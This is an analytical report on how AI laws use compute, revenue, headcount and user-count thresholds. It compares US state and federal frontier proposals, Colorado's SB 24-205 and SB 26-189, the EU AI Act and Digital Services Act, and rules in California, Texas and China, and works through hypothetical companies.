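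### Two federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft keeps the states' 10^26 threshold and largely follows their definition of a large frontier developer. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that it also adds a revenue condition to the lower tier, so a company would need gross revenue above $50 million to be a frontier developer at all.

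Crossing into the upper tier would bring heavier obligations than it does under state laws. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months afterwards. The auditor would judge whether the company had followed the law and whether its efforts against catastrophic risk were adequate. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the sponsors have since introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill that includes audits and transparency reports.

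Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, the same month. It would cover developers that meet both of these conditions:

1. They develop models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
2. They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The proposal has one tier, so a company that meets only one of the conditions would have none of its duties. Covered companies would publish a safety framework and a risk report every six months, and regularly engage an independent evaluator. The risk report would discuss all the models a developer offers to outsiders, including a large company's smaller ones. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million for inflation and have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. It also expects that a capability threshold may become necessary as the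 compute needed for dangerous models falls.

Revenue can also determine the size of a penalty. The Great American AI Act draft allows fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a year of maximum fines for one violation would total $365 million, just over 1% of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion. It suggests raising the daily maximum to 0.1% of annual revenue where that exceeds $1 million, which would be $30 million for the same company. Anthropic's framework also calls for penalties that rise with global revenue. Penalties that scale this way have no all-or-nothing threshold, so a small change in sales changes the fine only slightly.

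### Three companies under four triggers

In shorthand, with each condition standing for "more than" the stated amount, the four triggers are:

- **State laws:** 10^26 operations for the lower tier; 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue for the upper tier.
- **Great American AI Act draft:** 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue for the lower tier; 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue for the upper tier.
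- **Anthropic's framework:** 10^25 operations and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.
- **Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample:** $1 billion in research spending, last year or planned for this year.

Three invented companies show how much depends on the words "and" and "or".

| Company in 2027 | State laws | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample |
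|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab: no revenue, $3 billion in research spending, one model at 5 × 10^26 | Lower tier | No duties | Covered | Covered |
| Retailer: $80 billion in revenue, $400 million in AI research spending, one model at 1.2 × 10^26 | Upper tier | Upper tier | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Fast-growing lab: revenue up from $200 million to $3 billion, research spending up from $600 million to $2 billion, one model at 3 × 10^26 | Lower tier until 2028 | Lower tier until 2028, if it copies the states' look-back | Covered, unless the test uses the previous year | Covered once it plans the spending |

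**The research lab** is an independent company that is funded by investors and uses its model only internally. The states' laws make it a frontier developer, but this would have little effect. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report because it releases no model, and it doesn't have to send a summary of internal risks because only large frontier developers must do so. Unless a critical safety incident occurs, it can comply with SB 53 without telling the state that it has trained a frontier model.

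Under the draft Great American AI Act, the lab would not have to report even an incident, because it earns less than $50 million. The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI development, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects the suspension to affect the three frontier laws most. The lab could therefore lose its light state duties without taking on any federal ones.

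Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory of the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, has some of these features. The LessWrong post argues that the company could have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, under the federal draft, "wouldn't have to tell a soul". The company has raised more than $3 billion, which would easily pay for such a run, but this does not show that it has carried one out.

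Anthropic's test closes this gap because a developer can meet it through either revenue or research spending. The lab has no AI revenue, but its $3 billion in research spending is enough. The states could get the same result by defining a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Start-ups with modest budgets would stay in the lower tier.

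**The retailer** trains one large model for customer service. The states count its revenue from groceries and furniture, so it needs a full safety framework as soon as it qualifies as a frontier developer. Anthropic's framework would not cover it, because that framework counts only AI-derived revenue and the retailer's research budget is well below $1 billion. The outcome is less certain if the model also recommends products, because the framework does not define "AI-derived revenue" and a regulator might count some or all of the sales that follow a recommendation.

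Exempting the retailer is not clearly the better result. A thief who copied its weights would get the same model as if an AI company had trained it, and the retailer can easily afford to protect them. But a company that ran one training project and then stopped would gain little from keeping the permanent staff and procedures of a frontier laboratory. The states' broad definition of revenue is more cautious than Anthropic's narrow one, which is more likely to leave other industries alone.

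California sets a developer's tier by its revenue in the previous year, so a fast-growing lab can reach the revenue threshold months before the heavier duties apply. A lab that earned $200 million in 2026 stays in the lower tier throughout 2027, even if its 2027 sales reach $500 million at the end of April. In the remaining eight months, it can release several models to millions of customers without a safety framework. Likewise, a company whose sales collapse keeps the heavier duties until the following January.

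Without the look-back, a company's tier would change on the day its sales passed $500 million. The company might have to produce a framework overnight, and neither it nor the state would know the date in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample avoids much of the look-back's delay by including planned spending, which a company usually knows when it sets its budget. But a plan is harder for an outsider to verify than last year's accounts, so an inspector might need to see the budget.

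Anthropic's framework sets annual thresholds but doesn't specify which year they apply to. If Congress used the preceding calendar year, the framework would not cover the fast-growing lab in 2027, because its 2026 revenue of $200 million and research spending of $600 million would both be below the thresholds. If Congress used the current year or the previous twelve months, the framework would cover the lab well before 2028.

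### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's compute threshold became controversial in October 2026, after Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the draft the next day. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

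Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. In his view, smaller firms would have to pay for safeguards meant for much stronger systems, while rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily.

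Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is far below the frontier. GPT-4 probably passed it in 2023, and a training run of that size costs about $19 million at October 2026 rental prices. A law that used this threshold alone would cover many start-ups.

The June framework combines more than one trigger. A start-up that spends $19 million on a training run, earns $40 million from AI and has a research budget of $100 million would have no duties under it. Amodei had made this general point in August, when he said that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it supports exempt companies below a revenue or spending threshold, according to Fortune's *David Sacks Says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

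The circulating draft may have kept the revenue or spending test, but this is unconfirmed. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". This suggests that the test survived but does not establish its wording. The article describes the draft's definition of catastrophic harm and its court procedure but does not mention the test, and the reports of Sacks's remarks mention only the compute threshold.

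Sacks's objection is strong if the draft left out the test, but applies mainly to mid-sized companies if the draft kept it. A software firm with $600 million in AI revenue and one model at 2 × 10^25 operations would then have the same duties as the largest laboratories, even though its model might be years behind theirs. The number of such firms will probably grow as AI sales do, because Anthropic's adjustment covers inflation but not the industry's growth. Raising the compute threshold would exempt these firms, but it would also exempt rich companies whose most capable models need relatively little compute.

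Safety advocates criticized the same draft from the opposite side, mostly over the government's power to stop a dangerous model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to block a release than it is today. On October 20, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would revise the text.

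## Number of employees and small-business exemptions in fairness laws

Frontier laws impose additional duties on companies with high revenue. Under fairness laws, using AI in a consequential decision, such as choosing a tenant, triggers the duties, but small companies may be exempt from some of them. Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, included such an exemption, but its 2026 replacement, SB 26-189, does not.

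### Colorado's line at 50 employees

Headcount was only one condition of the exemption in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). A deployer qualified if it met all of these:

- It employed fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees.
- It did not train the system on its own data, and any continued learning by the system drew on other sources.
- It used the system only for purposes that the developer had disclosed.
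- It gave consumers any impact assessment that the developer had completed and passed on, if that assessment resembled the one the deployer would otherwise have written.

Full-time equivalents count hours rather than people, so a restaurant group with 80 half-time workers would have counted as 40 and qualified. A company also had to meet the conditions the whole time it used the system, so it lost the exemption as soon as it hired its fiftieth full-time worker. A threshold like this gives a growing company a reason to delay hiring, an effect that economists have measured at France's 50-employee threshold.

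The condition about continued learning was badly drafted. Read literally, it required a system that "continues learning", so a vendor's frozen model would not meet it. The legislature presumably meant that if the system kept learning, it should not learn from the deployer's data.

The exemption relieved deployers of three duties. The first was to have a written risk-management program, judged against standards such as the federal government's AI risk framework. The second was to assess the system's impact, and to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The third was to state on their website which high-risk systems they used and how they managed the risks.

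An exempt company still had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It had to tell them about the system before the decision, explain an adverse decision, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. If it discovered that the system had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

If all of a developer's customers were small and exempt, perhaps nobody would have assessed its tool. The developer had to supply the information a deployer needed for an impact assessment, but it didn't have to carry out the assessment itself. Developers had no size exemption, so a three-person software company would have owed its customers the same documentation as a large one.

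### Whether the 2026 law kept an exemption

Published summaries of SB 26-189 contradict each other on whether it exempts small organizations. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote in May that the new law had no exemption for small deployers. The legal news site LawFuel, in *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), described an exemption for organizations with 40 or fewer employees, down from 50, but advised readers to check the number against the enrolled bill, the final text that both chambers passed.

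The enrolled text confirms Alston & Bird's reading. The Colorado General Assembly defined a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado that deploys a covered ADMT" (automated decision-making technology). Neither that definition nor any other provision exempts a company because it has few employees. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) likewise writes in *A view from DC* that the duties apply to organizations of any size, including nonprofits.

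The lost exemption matters less than it first appears to, because the new law also dropped the duties that the exemption used to lift.

| Deployer's duty | SB 24-205, larger company | SB 24-205, exempt small company | SB 26-189, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk-management program | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No | No |
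| Website statement on risk management | Yes | No | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three-year records | Impact assessments | No | Records needed to show compliance |

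Compared with the 2024 exemption, a small deployer gains a record-keeping duty and a 30-day deadline, but no longer has a duty to use reasonable care or report discrimination. LawFuel argues that the new law may reach more organizations. This changes little for most small companies, since the old law already covered them for everything except the three duties it exempted them from.

### How size still matters in Colorado

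A law without a headcount threshold can still take size into account through flexible standards. SB 26-189 requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company with six employees can argue that this requires less of it than of a bank. According to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), a deployer's size and capacity would be factors in judging what is commercially reasonable under the draft rules of August 2026. Review would also be presumed reasonable when a decision denies someone a basic human need, which would seem to include housing.

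Such a standard avoids a sudden change in obligations at the fiftieth employee, but it is much harder to apply than a headcount, and a small company can't be sure in advance what it must do.

The details of the rules may matter more to small companies than the lack of an exemption. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require deployers to offer at least two ways to submit a request, have someone qualified monitor them, and name every source of the personal data the tool used, including the original source behind a data broker. None of these provisions is lighter for small companies.

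The department revised the draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the revision still assumed deployers know where their vendors get data. If third parties hold the relevant data, a deployer would also have 15 days to list them all. Crenshaw asked the department to require only categories of sources and to limit tracing to the company that directly supplied the data. This objection is strongest for small deployers, which have little power to make a vendor reveal its suppliers.

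Lenient enforcement may protect some small companies in practice. The attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible, unless they violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030. The attorney general's department has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, although Crenshaw notes that this statement isn't binding. A court order in xAI's lawsuit, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, bars the attorney general from enforcing the old law or its replacement for violations that occur until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

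The state has $46,190 and less than half of one extra staff position to carry out the law, so it is unlikely to inspect many small landlords or shops. But weak enforcement is a poor substitute for an exemption, because a careful small company will pay to comply with duties that its less careful competitor ignores.

### Lighter duties in Europe, and exemptions in Texas and California

The EU's AI Act covers small companies but reduces their compliance costs. Its fairness-related duties apply to listed high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. Small and medium-sized companies (fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in turnover) may submit simpler technical documentation and scale their quality-management system to their size.

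The July 2026 amendments extended this relief to "small mid-caps", which are companies too large for the first group but with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover. Under both definitions, a company can use its balance sheet instead of its turnover.

The relief includes lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, a large company faces a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the smaller groups, the maximum is whichever is lower:

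| Yearly turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum under the ordinary rule | Maximum with the relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €60,000 | €15 million | €60,000 |
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | €1.5 million |
| €150 million | €4.5 million | €15 million | €4.5 million |

Rejected applicants keep their protections under this approach, which is its main advantage over an exemption. But the paperwork relief mostly helps companies that build high-risk systems, because they write the technical documentation. A small company that buys a system and uses it on people benefits mainly from the lower fine. It must still follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system and, in most cases, tell people that it uses one.

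Texas considered a much broader exemption than the one in Colorado's 2024 law, which freed a 40-person company from three duties. HB 1709, the 2025 Texas bill on AI in important decisions, would have exempted every small business, as defined by the US Small Business Administration, from all its duties. The agency sets a different threshold for each industry, in employees or yearly receipts, and some manufacturers with more than 1,000 employees count as small. The bill did not pass. Texas instead enacted HB 149, which forbids deliberate discrimination with AI and has no general impact-assessment duty for private companies.

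California's rules for automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's, January 1, 2027, and do not use headcount at all. The state issued them under its privacy law, so they cover only businesses to which that law applies. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business is outside the rules if it falls below all three of these thresholds:

1. About $28 million in yearly gross revenue. The state had not yet published the adjusted figure for 2027.
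2. Personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households processed in a year.
3. More than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

A company is covered if it crosses any one of the thresholds. The second and third cover some small companies that handle a lot of personal data, which an employee count would miss. The revenue threshold works less well for this purpose because it covers a supermarket chain that uses a hiring tool ten times a year but misses a small lender that uses one every few minutes.

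California also regulates fewer tools. Its rules cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making, while Colorado's cover tools whose output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in the decision.

### Whether compliance costs are fixed

The usual argument for exempting small companies is that their compliance costs are largely fixed, their decisions affect fewer people, and they buy tools they cannot inspect.

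A cost is fixed if it stays the same however many decisions a company makes. The cost of compliance per adverse decision is

F ÷ N + v

where F is the fixed yearly cost, N is the number of adverse decisions and v is the extra cost of handling each one. Suppose that F is $6,000 for staff training, legal advice and notice templates, and that v is $10. These figures are invented, but they show how the burden falls.

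| Adverse decisions a year | Total cost | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $6,200 | $310 |
| 300 | $9,000 | $30 |
| 30,000 | $306,000 | $10.20 |

Colorado's 2024 exemption lifted duties whose workload depends little on how often a company uses a tool. An impact assessment, for example, takes about as much work for 20 uses as for 30,000. The workload of the remaining duties depends more on the number of people affected, since each rejected person needs an explanation and some will ask for a review. The exemption therefore covered roughly the right duties.

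The argument is weaker against the 2026 law, which no longer requires anyone to have a risk program or complete an impact assessment. The rules may restore some fixed costs, such as web forms and lists of data sources. A vendor could spread many of these costs over thousands of customers by building the notices and forms into its product. Developers already have to give deployers the information reasonably necessary for their notices, so this would be a natural service to sell.

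Published cost estimates are rough. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a company using a high-risk system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, or 0.5–0.8% of turnover for a business with €1 million in sales. But the cost of oversight depends partly on the number of decisions, and the proposal later changed. In Colorado, according to Crenshaw, the Department of Law has published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost businesses. Without one, it is unclear whether a small deployer would pay a few hundred dollars or many thousands.

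### How many people small companies affect

The second premise is true of a typical small company, but headcount is a weak proxy for the number of people affected. A factory with 400 employees might hire 30 people a year, while an online lender with 12 employees might decide on 200,000 loan applications. Under the 2024 law, the lender could qualify for the exemption but the factory could not. Headcount also becomes a weaker proxy as automation improves, because software lets a company make more decisions with fewer employees.

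Roughly 96% of American companies with employees have fewer than 50, and together these companies employ about a quarter of private-sector workers, or tens of millions of people. A threshold of 50 employees would therefore exempt nearly all companies from whichever duties it covers.

Errors in a shared tool can also be hard for any one small business to detect. Suppose 5,000 small landlords use the same screening program, each rejects 20 applicants a year, and 3% of those rejections result from matching an applicant to someone else's eviction record. The program causes 3,000 wrongful rejections a year, but each landlord makes only 0.6 of them on average and has about a 54% chance (0.97^20) of making none. Even a careful impact assessment by a single landlord would probably miss the pattern.

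Only the developer, or someone who can collect results from many landlords, is likely to see the pattern, so the landlord's exemption is not the main weakness in this example. The 2024 law required developers of any size to use reasonable care, document how they tested for discrimination, and report any they discovered. The 2026 law requires them to disclose known limitations and risks but not to look for unknown ones. Discovering the problem now depends largely on individual applicants who read their notices, spot the mistaken record and ask for a correction.

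### Tools that small companies cannot inspect

A dental practice with eight employees cannot examine the model behind its hiring software. Most larger buyers can't either, because the vendor treats the model as a trade secret. Larger buyers do have more power to demand test results or write audit rights into a contract.

Both the headcount limit and the other conditions of Colorado's 2024 exemption reflected this premise. A company lost the exemption if it trained the system on its own data or used it for a purpose the developer had not disclosed, because either could introduce a problem that the developer had no chance to find.

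Even so, a buyer makes many of the important choices. It decides whether to use the tool, what score is too low and how seriously to take an applicant's explanation. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft holds deployers responsible for understanding how the tool influenced a decision and how it used the person's data. A deployer that can't explain both would not comply. A small company whose vendor refuses to explain them would have to find another vendor or stop using the tool for such decisions.

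The strongest objection to exempting small companies is that the size of the decision-maker does not change the harm. Someone who loses an apartment because of another person's criminal record is harmed just as much whether the landlord has 20 employees or 2,000. That person needs an explanation and a chance to correct the record, and both cost relatively little per case. The objection supports keeping individual notices and rights for everyone. It is a weaker argument for requiring every small deployer to write its own impact assessment, which might not have found the error.

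### A 20-person landlord

A hypothetical company with 20 full-time employees owns 600 apartments in Colorado. At an average rent of $2,000 a month, it collects $14.4 million a year. It buys a tool that combines applicants' credit, employment and rental history into a score from 0 to 100, and an employee reads the score before deciding whether to accept each applicant. The company rejects 300 applicants a year.

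If the 2024 law had taken effect, the company would have been a deployer, because the tool was a substantial factor in decisions about housing. It would have qualified for the exemption if it used the tool as the vendor intended and didn't train it on its own tenant records. The company would still have had to notify all its applicants, explain the 300 rejections and offer appeals.

SB 26-189 covers a tool only if it materially influences the decision. An employee's involvement does not by itself exempt the tool. According to Crenshaw, the October draft presumes influence if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that a reviewer might reach the same result independently. The landlord could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the employee had independently reviewed substantial other information.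 A company that keeps few records would find this hard to prove.

If the law covers the tool, the landlord's duties from January 2027 follow this order:

1. It posts a prominent notice about the tool where people apply, such as beside the online form.
2. Within 30 days of a rejection, it sends the applicant a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's role in it. The August draft would also require the main reasons, and the score itself if it was one of them.
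3. On request, it gives the tool's name, version and developer and the sources of the data, to the extent that the vendor has supplied this information.
4. It lets the applicant correct wrong facts, such as an eviction that never happened. It doesn't have to correct the score as such.
5. Where commercially reasonable, it offers a review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision and does not simply defer to the score.
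6. It keeps records that show its compliance for at least three years.

A higher price can trigger the same obligations as a rejection. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord that relies only on an automated tool must send an adverse-outcome notice because it charges an applicant a $2,500 deposit, while other tenants of similar apartments paid as little as $1,500.

If the score relies on a report from a credit bureau or similar agency, the landlord may already owe the applicant a notice under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which reduces the extra work. The 2026 statute lets creditors use one notice to satisfy both laws. The August draft would extend this to other deployers, including landlords, if they add the missing information and send the notice within 30 days.

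The fifth duty is the hardest for a company this small. The reviewer needs training and enough information to understand what the score is based on, and the landlord may have only one leasing manager. The statute doesn't require a different person to review the original decision, so the same manager could perhaps reconsider the case, though the applicant might not gain much from that.

The same company would be in a different position under the other laws:

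| Law | Position of the 20-person landlord |
|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Three duties lifted, the rest kept |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | All deployer duties |
| Texas HB 1709, as proposed | Probably no duties, because federal standards would count it as a small business |
| California's rules, if its apartments were there | No duties: revenue below about $28 million, too few consumers and no data sales |
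| EU AI Act, if it operated in Europe | Deployer duties if the tool has a high-risk use, such as assessing creditworthiness; lower maximum fine |

In California, the landlord would cross the revenue threshold at about 1,170 apartments, even if it still had 20 employees. The rules would still not apply if an employee understood the score, analyzed the rest of the application and had authority to overrule the score, because they cover only tools that substantially replace human judgment.

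None of these exemptions protects the landlord from a claim under ordinary anti-discrimination law. In such a case, SB 26-189 divides fault between the deployer and the developer according to each one's share in the violation. Complying with the notice duties is not a defense, and a contract can't make the vendor cover liability for the landlord's own discriminatory acts.

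## Number of users as a trigger

A law can count the people a company's product reaches instead of the company's employees. This number is called deployment reach. It can be measured in several ways, and the results can differ widely for the same product. For example, a developer might offer the same model both as a chatbot and as a component for other companies' products.

| Measure of reach | Count |
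|---|---|
| Registered users of the chatbot | 4 million |
| Monthly active users of the chatbot | 900,000 |
| Business customers | 6,000 |
| People affected by those businesses' decisions and products | 30 million |

A threshold of one million would cover this developer if the law counted accounts or affected people, but not if it counted active users or business customers.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. It excludes people who only read the model's output or receive a decision based on it, because otherwise nearly every internet user would be within reach of the major models. This definition suits chatbots but not fairness laws. The tenant-screening program in the earlier example has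 5,000 users, all landlords, and the definition would exclude the 100,000 applicants they reject each year.

### Counting the users of a model

For a chatbot, Röttger and colleagues would count the registered users who send a model more than a set number of requests in a month. For visitors without accounts, they would count IP addresses, which is less accurate because one person may use several. The minimum should be above one request to exclude people who try the model only once.

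A model's users are harder to count when other companies build it into their products. A translation service might hold a single account with the developer and serve three million people. Under the study's proposal, the service would report its own users, and the regulator would add up the reports for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible. That may be optimistic for a popular model, since someone who uses it through a chatbot, an office program and a phone assistant would count three times.

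The AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply to models rather than products, so each model needs its own user count. A chatbot with 12 million users spread evenly over four models has three million users per model. Surveys can't provide these counts because most people don't know which model they are using. Downloads and search volume are public but don't show how many people use a model in a given month. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the figures have to come from the companies that host the models. This makes user numbers harder for outsiders to verify than training compute, which they can estimate from the hardware.

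They expect a sensible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. They expect the threshold for treating reach as a risk factor to be in the millions. Because there is little public data for setting either threshold, they suggest collecting reports for several months first. They do not address whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

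### Reach in the EU AI Act

To designate a model below the 10^25 presumption threshold, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for that decision. Five concern the model itself (its parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, and test results), and the other two concern its reach.

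One of these is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act gives no figure.

A model that passes 10,000 business users meets one criterion for the category, but the Commission must still make an "overall assessment", according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble. This assessment matters because 10,000 is a low number. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so a model could pass the threshold with about one in 3,000 of them. A bank with 20 million customers and a self-employed plumber also count as one user each.

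The Act is unclear about whether reach alone could make a model a systemic risk. The preamble says that a model should count as one if it has high-impact capabilities "or" a significant market impact due to its reach. But the Act's definition of systemic risk, which Röttger and colleagues quote, describes a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The provider of a popular but mediocre model could therefore argue that its model poses no such risk. This argument would have some force because the definition is legally binding and the preamble is not.

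It is also unclear whether the Commission has designated any model under Annex XIII. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. A provider must wait at least six months after a designation to ask for reassessment, and must give new reasons. The provider of a model that quickly loses its users could therefore remain under the extra duties for at least half a year.

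Those duties would only partly suit a model designated for its popularity. Protecting the model's weights from theft, for example, does little about political bias. The general duties to assess and reduce risks could cover bias. But the EU's code of practice, which describes how providers can meet the duties, treated bias as a secondary concern in the draft that Röttger and colleagues examined.

### The Digital Services Act's 45 million users

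The EU has more experience with user counts under its Digital Services Act, which covers platforms and search engines. The Act's threshold of 45 million average monthly users is 10% of the EU's population (Peers, 2026), and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes enough.

Services publish their own user counts every six months. Under the law, these counts include people without accounts. A platform must count anyone who posts content or sees content it hosts, and a search engine must count anyone who enters a query and sees results.

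The retailer Zalando disputed how to count the users of a mixed business. It sold its own stock and also hosted other sellers, and only the hosting made it a platform. More than 83 million people used the site, but Zalando estimated that only about 30 million counted, based on the other sellers' share of the value of sales. The EU's General Court rejected its challenge in September 2025, ruling that the Commission could count all 83 million because Zalando could not show which visitors had seen the other sellers' listings.

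Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online marketplaces do not create the kind of systemic risk the law addresses, so their size should not matter. The General Court disagreed in November 2025, holding that a marketplace with more than 45 million users could pose such risks, for instance by spreading illegal products. Both companies said they would appeal.

The Commission lost a related dispute a week after the Zalando judgment. It charges large platforms a supervisory fee based partly on their user numbers, and Meta and TikTok challenged how it had calculated the fee. The court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in them instead of in a delegated act. An AI law that bases fees or duties on the number of users would need to settle the counting method first.

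In November 2025, the Commission found the 45 million threshold well suited to its purpose, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*, a summary by UKE, Poland's communications regulator. The Commission was reviewing a rule that it enforces itself, but the threshold has at least been workable. By August 2026, the Commission had designated 28 services, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

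### How ChatGPT crossed the line

On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first generative AI service designated under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives the three services until January 2027 to comply. They must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security.

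OpenAI counts only the people who use ChatGPT's search function. Search Engine Land reported an average of 41.3 million monthly users for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold and up from 11.2 million in the previous period. Six months later the figure was 120.4 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

The count had therefore passed the threshold by October 2025, but the extra duties will start about 15 months later. Much of the delay came from a legal question. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* argued in February 2026 that the count was "unambiguous" and that the open question was whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. The other two designations depended more on accurate counting. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* gives 57.2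 million users for Reddit and about 46.6 million for Roblox, so if Roblox's figure were a 4% overcount, its true number of users would be below the threshold.

The designation may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only some ChatGPT users use search and that many conversations never involve the web. The decision does not appear to separate search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a system related to search, but they expect this to become clear only as the Commission supervises the company.

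A chatbot that never searches the web and has no public feed might stay outside this part of the law even with 100 million users. But a Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as xAI's Grok is.

Since July 2026, designation has also affected who enforces the AI Act. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, a designated platform or search engine. The Office should start from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act requires, but it can investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

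This changes little for ChatGPT, because the AI Office also supervises most systems whose provider built the underlying model. It matters more for a shopping site that builds an assistant on another company's model. Once the Commission designates the site, supervision of the assistant moves from a national authority to the AI Office, but the duties that apply to the assistant under the AI Act stay the same.

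### Lower thresholds in California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, applies to generative AI systems that people in the state can access and that have more than one million monthly visitors or users. Providers must offer a free tool that detects images, video and audio made by their own systems, embed a hidden marker in that content, and let users add a visible label. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the starting date from January 2026 to August 2, 2026. From 2027, the amendment also places duties on social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users.

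The law applies only to systems accessible in California, but it does not say that the million users must be there. On the natural reading, it covers a Japanese image generator with 1.2 million users even if only a few thousand of them are Californians. It also counts visitors, including people who open the site and never create anything. This broad scope does limited harm, because marking files automatically costs little per user.

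In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally, such as companion chatbots. A provider would need a security assessment on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It would also need one, whatever its size, when it launched the service or changed it substantially. The monthly threshold covers services with few accounts but many regular users, where emotional dependence is most likely.

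### A harmless app and a dangerous model

Suppose an app turns photographs into cartoon portraits and has 50 million monthly users in the EU. It exceeds the Digital Services Act's user threshold but has none of the extra duties, because it is neither a search engine nor a platform. If it added a public gallery where users share their portraits, it could become a platform. If the company could not tell who had looked at the gallery, the Zalando judgment suggests that the Commission could count all 50 million users. The company would then have to pay for yearly risk assessments and independent audits. If the app is available in California, it would have to mark its images there whether or not it added the gallery.

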